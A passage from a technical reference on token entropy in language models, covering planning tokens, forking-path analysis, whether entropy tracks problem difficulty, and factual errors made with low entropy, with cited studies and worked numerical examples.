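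*TIP* (2026) studies distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's probabilities. Keeping only the half of the tokens with the highest entropy usually worked at least as well as keeping all of them. Keeping fewer often did worse, apparently because this discarded tokens on which the small model was confident but the larger one disagreed.

### Most high-entropy tokens do not plan

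*Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) identified planning tokens without using entropy. The researchers collected phrases of three to five words from successful solutions, grouped those with similar meanings, and kept the groups that appeared in the most solutions. These groups included phrases like "let's try a different approach". They counted every token in such a phrase as a planning token and every other token as an execution token.

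Most planning tokens were in the top 30 percent by entropy, but fewer than 10 percent of high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. Many of the others seemed to reflect different ways of phrasing a step or carrying out a calculation.

Both findings can hold because planning tokens are rare. Suppose a chain has 1,000 tokens, of which 40 are planning tokens and 300 have high entropy. If 25 tokens are in both groups, then 63 percent of planning tokens have high entropy, but only 8 percent of high-entropy tokens are planning tokens. High entropy raises the chance that a token is a planning token from 4 percent to 8 percent, so a high-entropy token still probably isn't one. The true share may be somewhat higher than the study's figure, because its phrase list leaves out unusual ways of expressing a plan.

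The distinction also mattered in training. Rewarding entropy at every token made Qwen2.5-7B's responses longer without consistently improving accuracy. With extra weight on planning tokens, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 31.0 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 24.9 percent under ordinary reinforcement learning. Results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were mixed.

Papamichalis and Ruane show how a choice of phrasing can outrank a choice of substance. Let $s$ be the probability that the next token is a connective or formatting token. Token entropy then splits exactly into three parts:

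$$H = H_b(s) + s\,H_{\text{connective}} + (1-s)\,H_{\text{content}}$$

Here $H_b(s)$ is the entropy of whether a connective comes next, $H_{\text{connective}}$ is the entropy of which connective it would be, and $H_{\text{content}}$ is the entropy of the token if it is something else. In an example adapted from the paper, a model about to start a new sentence has an even chance of writing a connective. Five connectives are equally likely, and content entropy is 0.08 nats. In the middle of a calculation, the chance of a connective is 2 percent, only one connective is possible, and content entropy is 1.34 nats. Total entropy is 1.54 nats at the start of the sentence and 1.41 nats in the calculation, so ranking by token entropy puts the less substantive choice first.

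Connectives can still influence what comes next. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the choice of connective carried about 0.81 nats of information about the first content token after it. "But" and "so" tend to introduce different content, as they do in human writing. This is evidence only about the next few words, and the final answer may be the same whichever connective the model picks.

### Next words and final answers

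A model can have many possible next words when only one answer is likely. It can also have only one likely next word when the answer depends on that word. Suppose a user asks a model how many pencils Sam has left after buying 3 packs of 8 and giving away 5. The probabilities below are invented.

| Position | Next token | Probability | Chance of ending with 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the response | So | 0.40 | 0.97 |
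| Start of the response | First | 0.30 | 0.97 |
| Start of the response | Now | 0.30 | 0.97 |
| After "3 × 8 =" | 24 | 0.97 | 1 |
| After "3 × 8 =" | 21 | 0.03 | 0 |

Token entropy is 1.09 nats at the opening word and 0.13 nats after the equals sign. The opening word doesn't affect the answer, but if the sampler draws "21" after the equals sign, the model subtracts 5 and answers 16. With a threshold of 0.672 nats, the opening word would count as a fork and the result of the multiplication would not.

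The effect of a token on the outcome can be measured as the expected fall in the entropy of the final answer once the token is known:

$$I = H(\text{answer}) - \sum_w p(w)\,H(\text{answer} \mid w)$$

The value of $I$ is zero for the opening word and 0.13 nats for the result of the multiplication. It cannot exceed the token entropy at that position, so high entropy allows a large average effect but doesn't guarantee one. Because $I$ is an average, it can be small even when a rare token would completely change the answer.

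In *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, Pang, Cao and Luo (2025) found a high-entropy position where a model was split between "company" and "company's", a choice that mattered little. They were studying versions of Qwen3-8B that judged whether two numbers in company reports referred to the same fact. To find positions where the choice of token affected the answer, they took the five highest-entropy positions in each response, tried three alternative tokens at each, and generated ten continuations from every alternative. They counted a position as a fork if, for at least one alternative, more than half of the continuations ended in a different answer.

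In a model trained on human explanations before reinforcement learning, the forks included "different", "not" and "annual". With reinforcement learning alone, they included "but", "if" and "because". Connectives can therefore be real forks. Starting from high-entropy positions saves computation but would miss a case like the multiplication above.

A token's position in the response also seems to matter. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) reports that replacing high-entropy tokens early in a response affected accuracy, while replacing those near the end had little effect.

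Some researchers have reported success in shortening chains of reasoning by deleting low-entropy steps, and others by deleting high-entropy tokens. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* compared both strategies with random deletion in the six open models described earlier. Deleting whole sentences with the highest or lowest entropy was not reliably better than deleting sentences at random.

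Keeping individual low-entropy tokens did help on mathematics, mostly because they included the numbers. When the researchers kept only number tokens and copied in their activations from the full chain, 10 to 20 percent of the tokens were enough to almost restore the original accuracy on AIME 2025. The model may have recovered some of this accuracy by copying the answer, which often appears before the end of the chain. Papamichalis and Ruane found that deleting statements of the answer, while leaving the rest of the chain intact, reduced a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 75.5 to 41.2 percent on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

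### Forking Paths Analysis

The most direct way to find forks is to try the alternatives at every position. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, introduced a method for this and applied it to GPT-3.5, a model that is now several generations old. Their procedure, Forking Paths Analysis, works as follows:

1. Generate one response by greedy decoding, and record the most probable tokens at each position.
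2. At each position, take every token with a probability of at least 5 percent, up to ten of them. Add each one to the response so far and generate 30 continuations.
3. Use a second model to extract the final answer from each continuation.
4. Combine the answers into a distribution for that position, weighting them by the probabilities of the tokens that led to them.
5. Follow this distribution along the response, and use a statistical model to look for abrupt changes.

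One question involved an American actress born on 19 June 1972. For the first 33 tokens, the most likely final answer was Robin Tunney, the correct one. At the next token the model wrote "Mia", the start of "Mia Sara", and almost all continuations from there ended with the wrong actress. Confidence in the final answer rose from about 40 percent at the start of the response to nearly 100 percent at the end. Measuring confidence only at the end would not have shown how easily the answer could have been different.

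Some forks were harder to anticipate, such as one in a word problem about electricity use, where the most likely answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening parenthesis or the word "by".

The team analysed about 30 questions for each of seven tasks. It found at least one abrupt change in 63 percent of responses on a task that required joining the last letters of four names, 43 percent on MMLU and 27 percent on GSM8K. It found none on a simple task about tracking coin flips. Many responses therefore have no fork that the method can detect.

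The method ignores alternatives with a probability below 5 percent, so it would miss the "21" in the pencil example. Resampling also takes about a million tokens for each response analysed, though Bigelow and colleagues suggested that activations might eventually predict forks without it.

With only 30 continuations, chance can also make the distribution appear to change abruptly. If half of all possible continuations lead to a certain answer, the share in a sample of 30 will typically be off by about 9 percentage points. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis with 200 continuations per alternative on 100 multiple-choice questions, and with 1,000 on two of them. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct at every token and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B at every sentence.

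Most of the small fluctuations were sampling noise. With more continuations, the distribution of answers stayed constant or changed slowly over long stretches and jumped sharply at only a few points. If one token in five were a real fork, such jumps should be much more common. But the continuations were fairly short, at no more than 400 tokens for the first model and 1,536 for the second, so the pattern may differ in the much longer chains that reasoning models write for problems like those in AIME.

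## Does entropy track how hard a problem is?

A problem can be hard in at least three senses. People may find it hard, as measured by their ratings or by how often they fail to solve it in competitions. A particular model may solve it in only a small share of its attempts. Or a correct solution may need a lot of reasoning. Researchers have compared entropy with all three, and also with whether a single response is correct.

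A long sum can be easy in one sense and hard in another. Most people would call adding 200 three-digit numbers easy, because each step is primary-school arithmetic. But it takes 199 additions, and a model that gets 99 percent of additions right would reach the correct total only about 14 percent of the time. A problem rated as very difficult can also have an answer that is easy to guess. *DeepMath-103K* (He, Liang and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of about 103,000 mathematics problems with difficulty ratings. One problem, rated 9 out of 10, is to find how many structurally different projective planes (geometries in which any two lines meet at exactly one point) can exist on a countably infinite set of points. The answer is $2^{\aleph_0}$, the number of real numbers. A model could guess this in a few tokens, and a program that checks only the final answer would mark it correct.

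Human and model difficulty agree only moderately. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models of 8 to 70 billion parameters two sets of American competition problems, HARP and E2H-AMC. They measured a problem's difficulty by the share of models that failed it, then compared this with human-derived labels. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.35 on HARP and 0.54 on E2H-AMC. One HARP problem gives $\sqrt{x+2} = 2$ and asks for $(x+2)^2$. Qwen3-8B was the only model to get it wrong, yet it answered correctly when the researchers reworded the problem in seven ways. A single attempt is therefore weak evidence of a model's success rate.

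Researchers often use response length to estimate how much reasoning a problem needs, which is hard to observe. This can mislead, because models sometimes stop early without solving the problem. In *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), the average length of Claude Opus 4.6's failed attempts fell from 101,700 tokens on the easiest group of problems to 73,900 on the hardest. Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 31,300 to 19,900.

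### First-token entropy and rated difficulty

Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, compared entropy directly with difficulty ratings for DeepMath problems. They tested three open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each problem, they recorded the final-layer activations at the last token of the prompt, then trained a linear regression probe to predict the difficulty rating from them. The table gives the Spearman correlations of the probe's predictions and first-token entropy with the ratings.

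| Model | Probe | Entropy | Entropy, holding the probe constant | Probe, holding entropy, prompt length and topic constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| DeepSeek distill | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| Llama | 0.82 | 0.18 | −0.08 | 0.29 |

Entropy tended to be higher on problems with higher difficulty ratings, clearly in Qwen but only slightly in Llama. The probe tracked these ratings much better than entropy did in all three models.

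The last two columns are partial correlations. A partial correlation measures how closely two quantities are related after removing whatever a third quantity explains of each. Writing $H$ for entropy, $D$ for rated difficulty and $P$ for the probe's prediction,

$$\rho_{HD \cdot P} = \frac{\rho_{HD} - \rho_{HP}\,\rho_{PD}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{HP}^2)(1-\rho_{PD}^2)}}$$

The product $\rho_{HP}\,\rho_{PD}$ is the correlation that entropy and difficulty would have if the probe's prediction fully accounted for the relationship between them. For Qwen, the published figures imply a correlation of about 0.51 between entropy and the probe, which makes the product 0.43. The actual correlation between entropy and difficulty is 0.60. Dividing the difference of 0.17 by the denominator, about 0.46, gives a partial correlation of 0.37. For Llama, the product is about 0.22, slightly more than the actual correlation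 of 0.18, so the partial correlation is slightly negative.

In Qwen, then, entropy carries some information about the ratings that the probe misses. The model computes first-token entropy from the same activations that the probe reads, but a linear probe can only take a weighted sum of them, and entropy is a nonlinear function. In the other two models, entropy adds almost nothing to the probe.

The comparison gives the probe an advantage because training fitted thousands of weights to the difficulty ratings, whereas entropy is a single number that wasn't fitted to anything. Lee and colleagues also tried a regression on entropy alone, which did much worse than the probe. However, a straight-line fit to one number can only preserve or reverse the order of the problems, so it can't give entropy a stronger rank correlation. When the researchers applied the trained probes to MATH-500, a set of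 500 competition problems with its own five difficulty levels, the correlations were only 0.47 for Qwen, 0.25 for the DeepSeek model and 0.41 for Llama. Part of the probe's advantage on DeepMath probably came from training on similar problems with the same kind of ratings.

Lee and colleagues describe the difficulty ratings as human, but He and colleagues obtained them from GPT-4o. They gave it the grading guidelines of Art of Problem Solving, an online mathematics community, and averaged six ratings for each problem. *Less is More Tokens* (2025) reproduces the scale, on which 1 is for beginners' problems and 8 is for high-level Olympiad problems. Most of DeepMath comes from a question-and-answer forum rather than from competitions. One of its problems, an integral around an ellipse, is rated 8, although such integrals are common exercises in university calculus. GPT-4o may have been judging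 partly how advanced the subject was. The models' accuracy falls as the ratings rise, so the ratings aren't arbitrary, but they are one model's estimate of how people would grade a problem.

This could explain the last column of the table. Qwen's probe had a correlation of 0.85 with the ratings, but only 0.10 after the researchers controlled for entropy, prompt length and topic. Much of its success may have come from recognising the kind of problem. It probably detects more than topic, though, because on MATH-500 its average correlation within a single subject was 0.49, about the same as across all subjects.

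First-token entropy depends on how the model opens its response, which limits its use as a measure of difficulty. He and colleagues show three DeepSeek-R1 solutions to one problem, all beginning "Okay, so". The DeepSeek model in the experiment learned from R1's reasoning. If that model nearly always opens the same way, its first-token entropy can't vary much with difficulty.

Lee and colleagues also tracked both measures through Qwen's responses. The probe's estimate of difficulty stayed fairly steady until the response was complete, then dropped. In an example they examined token by token, the probe gave high readings at numbers, while entropy there was mostly close to zero. They argue that numbers deserve attention because a mistake in one can affect all the reasoning after it. The pencil problem in the previous section supports this. But the probe was trained only on the last token of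 each prompt, so a high reading in the middle of a calculation may not mean that the step is difficult.

### Does the model use the information?

To find out whether the activations that the probe reads affect behaviour, Lee and colleagues strengthened some of Qwen's attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, and weakened others. They chose final-layer heads whose output moved the probe's reading in opposite directions on easy and hard problems. The changes moved the probe's difficulty estimate up or down as intended, but this was close to guaranteed because they had selected the heads for their effect on that probe.

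They then ran a stricter test with a second probe, trained on separate problems. They also made the same changes to random heads and to heads with similarly strong activations. The table shows how far each intervention moved the second probe's estimate when the aim was to make problems look easier, so the numbers should be negative.

| Model | Chosen heads | Random heads | Heads of similar strength |
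|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | −0.14 | −0.37 | −0.16 |
| DeepSeek distill | −0.65 | −0.07 | +0.54 |
| Llama | −0.27 | +0.01 | −0.06 |

The chosen heads had the largest effect in the DeepSeek model and Llama. In Qwen, random heads had a larger effect, even though the researchers had first identified the chosen heads in that model. Trying to raise the estimate worked less well. Altering the chosen heads raised it by 0.38 in the DeepSeek model, barely changed it in Llama and lowered it slightly in Qwen. In the DeepSeek model, altering heads of similar strength instead raised it by 0.83.

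The interventions did change response length. Qwen's responses became 108 tokens shorter on average when the researchers pushed it towards "easy", and Llama's became 267 tokens longer when they pushed it towards "hard". In the DeepSeek model, both interventions produced shorter responses than the same changes to other heads of similar strength. The targeted heads influence the output, but the results do not establish that they do so by representing difficulty.

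Evidence that activations contain information about difficulty is stronger. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained probes on 60 models. The probes' best correlation was 0.88 with ratings based on human competition results and 0.58 with ratings based on language models' success rates. They conclude that models represent difficulty for humans better than difficulty for other models. But the human ratings were for competition problems and the model-based ratings were for GSM8K's school-level problems, so the gap may come from the difference in problems.

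They also steered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B along the direction their probe had found. Steering towards "easy" shortened its responses and improved its accuracy on MATH-500 at every difficulty level. In their example, the unsteered model repeats a fragment of a word until it reaches the length limit, while the steered model solves the problem. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from preventing such repetition rather than changing the model's estimate of difficulty.

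### Mean entropy and success rates

First-token entropy comes before any reasoning, so entropy over the whole response might be a better guide. Bao and colleagues tested mean response entropy on 500 problems from each of their two competition sets. They defined difficulty as the share of the other models that failed, leaving out the model under test so that its own mistakes didn't count towards the measure. They compared entropy with three alternatives:

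| Signal | E2H-AMC | HARP | Both sets, correct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent answers to seven rewordings | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Response length | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Mean response entropy | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.14 |

The figures are Spearman correlations with difficulty, averaged over the available models. Mean response entropy had by far the weakest correlation of the four signals. The last column includes only problems the model solved, which tests whether a signal does more than separate right answers from wrong ones. On these problems, the other three signals still correlated moderately with difficulty, but entropy correlated very little.

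A model's answers to reworded versions of a problem can reveal difficulty even when it gets the original right. Qwen3-8B solved a HARP problem, an equation in complex numbers, that six of the eight models got wrong. When the researchers reworded the problem in seven ways, the model gave the correct answer twice, the same wrong answer three times and no usable answer twice.

Response length may partly explain why mean entropy tracked difficulty so poorly, since harder problems drew longer responses and length can lower the mean. Bao and colleagues controlled for correctness but not for length, so their results could understate the relationship. Their measure of difficulty is also somewhat noisy. When they split the eight models into two groups of four, the two groups' difficulty rankings correlated at 0.85 on E2H-AMC but only 0.52 on HARP.

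The relationship was even less stable outside mathematics. Bao and colleagues tested three models on reading comprehension and logical deduction, and in several cases entropy was higher on easier problems. They also tried choosing a reasoning strategy for each problem based on entropy, response length, and the gap between the two most likely tokens. Qwen3-8B scored 85.6 percent this way and 85.8 percent when it used ordinary step-by-step reasoning every time.

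Entropy can also change when the question stays the same. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *How Chain-of-Thought Works?*, compared prompts with and without examples of step-by-step reasoning on models of 2 to 70 billion parameters. On multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, entropy was substantially lower with the examples, although a human rating of the questions' difficulty would be the same in both cases. Entropy was also lower for correct answers than for incorrect ones, but this doesn't establish whether entropy tracks difficulty.

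### How entropy changes over a response

A mean ignores the order of high and low values. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) used how uncertainty changed over a response to predict whether the response was correct. They tested five open models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on GSM8K and on ProntoQA, a set of short logic problems. At every token, they measured entropy and two other kinds of uncertainty, both for the next token and for the eventual answer. They summarised each series by its average in the first quarter, middle half and last quarter of the response, the slope of a straight line through it, and how well that line fitted. They then trained a simple classifier on these features.

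The researchers report results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen correct response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose three correct responses score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two incorrect ones score 0.6 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a correct response with an incorrect one, and the correct response scores higher in five of them, so AUROC is 0.83. AUROC measures how well the scores rank responses, not whether the scores are calibrated.

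The best result with all the features was 0.807, for Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K. Next-token entropy alone gave 0.68 to 0.79 on GSM8K, depending on the model. On ProntoQA, it gave 0.81 for Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.53 to 0.66 for the other four models, so the method doesn't carry over reliably from arithmetic to logic. Incorrect responses generally had higher entropy throughout, and it usually fell less as the response went on.

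AUROC on GSM8K still reached 0.801 when the classifier used only the first 300 tokens of each response. Grünefeld and colleagues take this as a sign that errors can be detected early, but a GSM8K solution often takes only a few hundred tokens, so in many cases the classifier may have seen most of the response. They report no test that holds length constant. If incorrect responses tend to be longer, a slope measured per token could reflect length as well as how uncertainty changes during the response.

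Each model also gave only one response per problem, so the data can't show whether a classifier that does well is detecting hard problems or failed attempts. Sampling many responses to each problem and comparing correct and incorrect attempts at the same problem would separate the two.

One of their examples is a dice question that is ambiguous rather than hard. Qwen3-0.6B correctly computes probabilities of 50 and 25 percent, but "how much more likely" could mean the difference or the ratio. In the incorrect response, the model chooses the ratio, and its uncertainty at that point rises to about 2.4 times the local average. But the largest peaks in both the correct and incorrect responses come at the opening and at the "Final Answer" heading, where the model is moving between parts of the text.

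*TrAC* (2026) combines a profile of this kind with a check of whether the model gives the same answer twice. After the reasoning ends, a program adds a fixed cue, has the model state its answer again and compares the two. Like the classifiers of Grünefeld and colleagues, *TrAC* estimates whether a response is correct, not how hard the problem is.

### Falling entropy and the count of high-entropy tokens

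*ERR+*, the source of the two AIME attempts compared at the start of this reference, also looks at many attempts together. The researchers repeatedly sampled from all the attempts at AIME 2024 problems, separated correct from incorrect ones, and averaged each group's entropy curves after stretching or compressing them to the same number of points. Entropy fell more sharply in the correct attempts. Rescaling makes the curves' shapes easier to compare, but it doesn't remove other effects of length. Easier problems also contribute more of the correct attempts and harder ones more of the incorrect attempts, so some of the difference may come from the problems rather than from whether an attempt succeeded.

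ERR+ turns this finding into a training reward. For a chain of reasoning with $T$ tokens, the score is

$$\frac{\sum_{t=2}^{T} \max(H_{t-1} - H_t - \epsilon,\, 0)}{\ln(T+1)}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small allowance for noise. The score adds up every fall in entropy from one token to the next and ignores the rises. Entropy that alternates between 1 and 0 nats would therefore earn a high score without any overall decline. The score also tends to grow with length, despite the division by a logarithm. If the falls add up to 0.1 nats per token, a chain of 1,000 tokens scores 14.5 and one of 10,000 tokens scores 109.

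ERR+ training limits the incentive to write more by capping the reward and, in a later phase, favouring responses that are shorter than the model's other attempts at the same problem. That phase estimates a problem's difficulty from the average length of those attempts. So although ERR+ uses entropy to judge the quality of reasoning, it relies on length to allow for harder problems.

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *ARES*, studied more directly how entropy relates to difficulty and correctness, using models that work with both images and text. They averaged entropy over short runs of tokens, because a peak at a single token often came from punctuation or wording. Averages over four to eight tokens located the important points in the reasoning better than single-token entropy did. They then counted high-entropy tokens in responses to easy, medium and hard problems.

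Correct responses had fewer high-entropy tokens than incorrect ones on easy problems, but more on hard problems. The researchers concluded that models should explore less on easy problems and more on hard ones, and designed their training to encourage this.

Length followed the same pattern, with correct responses shorter than incorrect ones on easy problems and longer on hard ones. Chen and colleagues did not hold length constant, and they argue that it grows roughly in proportion to the number of high-entropy tokens. The token count may therefore measure little more than response length. Their method also first trains the model on short solutions to easy problems and long solutions to hard ones, which would itself link length to difficulty.

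Even so, the reversal matters when using such a count as a warning sign. A limit chosen using easy problems, where many high-entropy tokens suggest a mistake, would tend to reject correct solutions to hard problems and accept attempts that the model abandoned too soon.

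## Wrong answers given with low entropy

If high entropy were a reliable sign of trouble, answers given with low entropy should be safe to accept. Short factual questions are a good test because their answers are only a few tokens long and easy to check. Researchers use "hallucination" to mean a false statement that a model presents as fact, but most of the studies below use it for any answer that doesn't match the reference answer.

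### How well entropy predicts factual errors

Entropy predicts many factual errors, even when it comes from a single token. Gabriel and Wang, in *The First Token Knows*, tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 questions from each of two collections, PopQA and TriviaQA. They computed the entropy $H$ of the 100 most likely tokens at the first position that contained part of the answer, skipping openers such as "Answer:", and converted it into a confidence score:

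$$\varphi = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln 100}$$

For comparison, they sampled ten more answers to each question and measured how many agreed in meaning with the original. The first-token score had a mean AUROC of 0.820 for separating right answers from wrong ones, compared with 0.793 for agreement among samples and 0.700 for the confidence that the models stated in words. The advantage over sampling was statistically significant in only three of the six combinations of model and dataset, so scoring a single answer seems to have worked about as well as sampling ten more.

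An AUROC of 0.82 still means that in 18 percent of pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the wrong answer gets the higher confidence score. The first-token score worked better on PopQA (0.875) than on TriviaQA (0.764). The models answered only 24 percent of the PopQA questions correctly, so many of their errors there were probably guesses. When a model guesses, it tends to spread probability over several names. The conditions also favour the method because the answer starts almost immediately, unlike in the DeepMath experiment.

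Repeated sampling also predicts errors in commercial models. In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) gave 130 prompts to each of GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, for 520 prompt-model pairs. The prompts were school-level word problems from GSM8K, multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and instructions with a checkable constraint, such as writing a sentence without digits. For each pair, they sampled five responses at temperature 0.7, took the majority answer and computed choice entropy.

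| Five samples | Pairs | Wrong majority answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 421 | 40 | 9.5% |
| Some disagree | 99 | 61 | 61.6% |

Disagreement among the samples was therefore a strong sign of error. Answering only when all five agreed would have raised accuracy from about 81 to 90.5 percent but left 19 percent of prompts unanswered. Disagreement predicted errors much better on the constraint prompts (AUROC 0.963) than on word problems (0.680) or multiple-choice questions (0.656). Across models, AUROC ranged from 0.643 for GPT-4o, which made few errors, to 0.799 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

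### Why repeated sampling misses some errors

In the same table, 40 of the 101 wrong answers were unanimous, so accepting every unanimous answer would have let through about two in five of the errors.

If a model gives a particular wrong answer with probability $q$ each time, the chance that $N$ samples all agree on it is $q^N$. When $q$ is 0.8, five samples all give the wrong answer 33 percent of the time and twenty samples only 1 percent of the time, so taking more samples usually reveals some disagreement. When $q$ is 0.99, the figures are 95 and 82 percent. When $q$ is 1, more sampling never produces a different answer. Choice entropy is then zero, just as it is when a model always gives the right answer, so no formula based only on how far the samples agree can distinguish the two cases.

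A low temperature makes the problem worse. If an answer is a single token and the model gives the wrong one a probability of 0.8 and the right one 0.2, sampling at temperature 0.7 changes these to 0.88 and 0.12. The chance that five samples all give the wrong answer rises from 33 to 52 percent.

*Bold Claims or Self-Doubt?* (2025) uses repetition to classify errors instead of detecting them. It labels a wrong answer "overconfident" if the model keeps giving it and "unaware" if the answers vary, and trains a classifier on the model's activations to tell the two types apart. Finding out that a repeated answer is wrong requires other evidence, such as a reference source or the same model's answer to a different prompt.

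### Errors on questions the model can answer

A model might repeat a wrong answer because it learned something false. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, tried to exclude this explanation by studying only questions that the model could answer correctly. They used TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google, and tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, plus the base version of Gemma-2-27B. The procedure had three steps:

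1. Ask the plain question and generate one answer by greedy decoding and five by sampling at temperature 0.5. If the model consistently gives the reference answer, count it as knowing the answer.
2. Ask again after an introduction that shouldn't change the answer, and keep the cases in which greedy decoding now gives a wrong one. One introduction sounds like a child asking for help with a school project. The other describes two students, Alice and Bob, taking a hard test, and contains deliberate spelling mistakes.
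3. Measure certainty by the probability of the first answer token, by its lead over the second most likely token, and by semantic entropy.

The introductions seldom caused errors. In the final data, which excluded many borderline cases such as synonyms of the right answer, the 7 to 9 billion parameter models got between 2 and 20 percent of the known questions wrong. An error counted as certain if it was above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, and between 10 and 40 percent of the errors were. Some errors will always be above such a threshold, but these were often very confident. About a fifth of Mistral-7B-Instruct's errors after the child's introduction had a first-token probability of at least 0.9. For the base model, the corresponding probability was only 0.5. Certainty was about the same in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma as in the smaller one, or slightly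 higher.

In one example, Mistral-7B-Instruct had correctly named Scholastic as the publisher of *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*. After the child's introduction, it answered "J.K. Rowling" with a probability of 0.99. Token entropy at that point must have been below 0.2 nats, no matter how the model spread the remaining 0.01 of probability.

In this study, however, certainty doesn't always mean low token entropy. The paper also lists an answer from the base version of Gemma-2-9B with a semantic entropy of zero but a first-token probability of 0.31. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.31, token entropy is at least 1.27 nats. The model seems to have had several likely ways to begin an answer whose meaning hardly varied.

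That answer may not have been an error. The question was what measures the number of species in an area. The reference answer was "biodiversity", and the model wrote "species richness", which is the standard term. Another of the paper's six examples is the question of who played the mother in *Lost in Space*. The reference answer is June Lockhart, from the 1960s series, and the model named Molly Parker, who played the part in the 2018 remake. Some of the errors made with certainty are therefore probably correct answers that the dataset doesn't list, and their true share may be lower than 10 to 40 percent.

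The certain errors recurred on the same questions under both introductions more often than chance would predict. The researchers measured this overlap by dividing the number of questions that produced certain errors under both introductions by the number that did so under either. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, using first-token probability, the overlap was 36 percent, compared with 8 percent for random sets of errors of the same size. Anyone trying to catch these errors by switching from one introduction to the other would therefore have missed many of them, although the plain question exposed them all, by design.

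Six correct answers to a plain question are good evidence that a model has stored a fact, but they don't prove it. *HACK*, a follow-up by Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), checked this by steering, which means changing the model's activations. If steering makes a model produce the right answer, the model must have had that answer available. Steering reduced errors by up to 22 percent on questions the models had passed, and improved results by less than 8 percent on questions they had consistently failed. This supports the distinction between the two groups, although steering left most of the errors in the first group uncorrected. *HACK* reported that the frequency of confident errors despite knowledge was 9 to 43 percent.

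### Where the answer is decided

Even when the tokens in a wrong answer mostly have low entropy, the model can have come close to choosing a different token at one of them. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, call the position where a model starts to give its answer the "commitment step". In one response from the instruction-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, entropy spikes early, when the model settles on an answer about Britain, and again later, when it chooses the name "Nicola".

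Errors can begin where entropy spikes. *Entropogram-guided Visual Realignment Decoding* (2026) studies models that process images as well as text, and shows cases in which a model starts to contradict the image as entropy jumps. In one case, the model describes only some of the objects as fragile when the image shows that others are too. But these examples of errors can't show how often a spike leads to a correct answer.

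Yeom and colleagues collected 500 full-sentence answers from Qwen3.5-9B and lined them up at the commitment step, where the model settles on an answer. Average entropy peaked there for both right and wrong answers. The peak was higher for wrong answers, but the two groups overlapped heavily, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The commitment step was the position with the highest entropy in only 20 percent of answers, so a spike doesn't reliably show where the model made its decision.

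The researchers then measured the right answer's total probability at the commitment step by adding up the probabilities of all tokens that could begin an accepted form of it. In one example, the right answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. "Saint" has a probability of 0.244, "C" 0.131 and "St" 0.115, and rarer forms bring the total to 0.501. Greedy decoding still picks "Mos", the start of a wrong answer, because its probability of 0.312 is higher than that of any single token that begins the right answer.

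To measure how common this is, they gave each of nine instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models 3,000 short questions and counted the wrong answers where the right answer had a combined probability of at least 0.2 at the first token. The table shows results for six of the models.

| Model | Accuracy | Errors with at least 0.2 on the right answer | Errors of this kind with a wrong first token | Mean probability of that wrong token |
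|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 8.3% | 16% | 2.9% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29.4% | 32% | 6.0% | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 36.4% | 41% | 6.0% | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 14.8% | 16% | 3.3% | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.8% | 33% | 8.8% | 0.46 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 44.7% | 47% | 10.2% | 0.49 |

The third and fourth columns are both percentages of all wrong answers. Larger models made fewer errors, but a larger share of their errors were of this kind. In about four-fifths of these cases, across models, the first token fitted the right answer and the response went wrong later, as when a model writes "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". A high probability for "Adam" doesn't show that "Adam Smith" was ever a likely answer, so we can't conclude that the 70B model had the right answer available in 47 percent of its errors. The fourth column is the safer estimate because it includes only errors that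 were already wrong at the first token.

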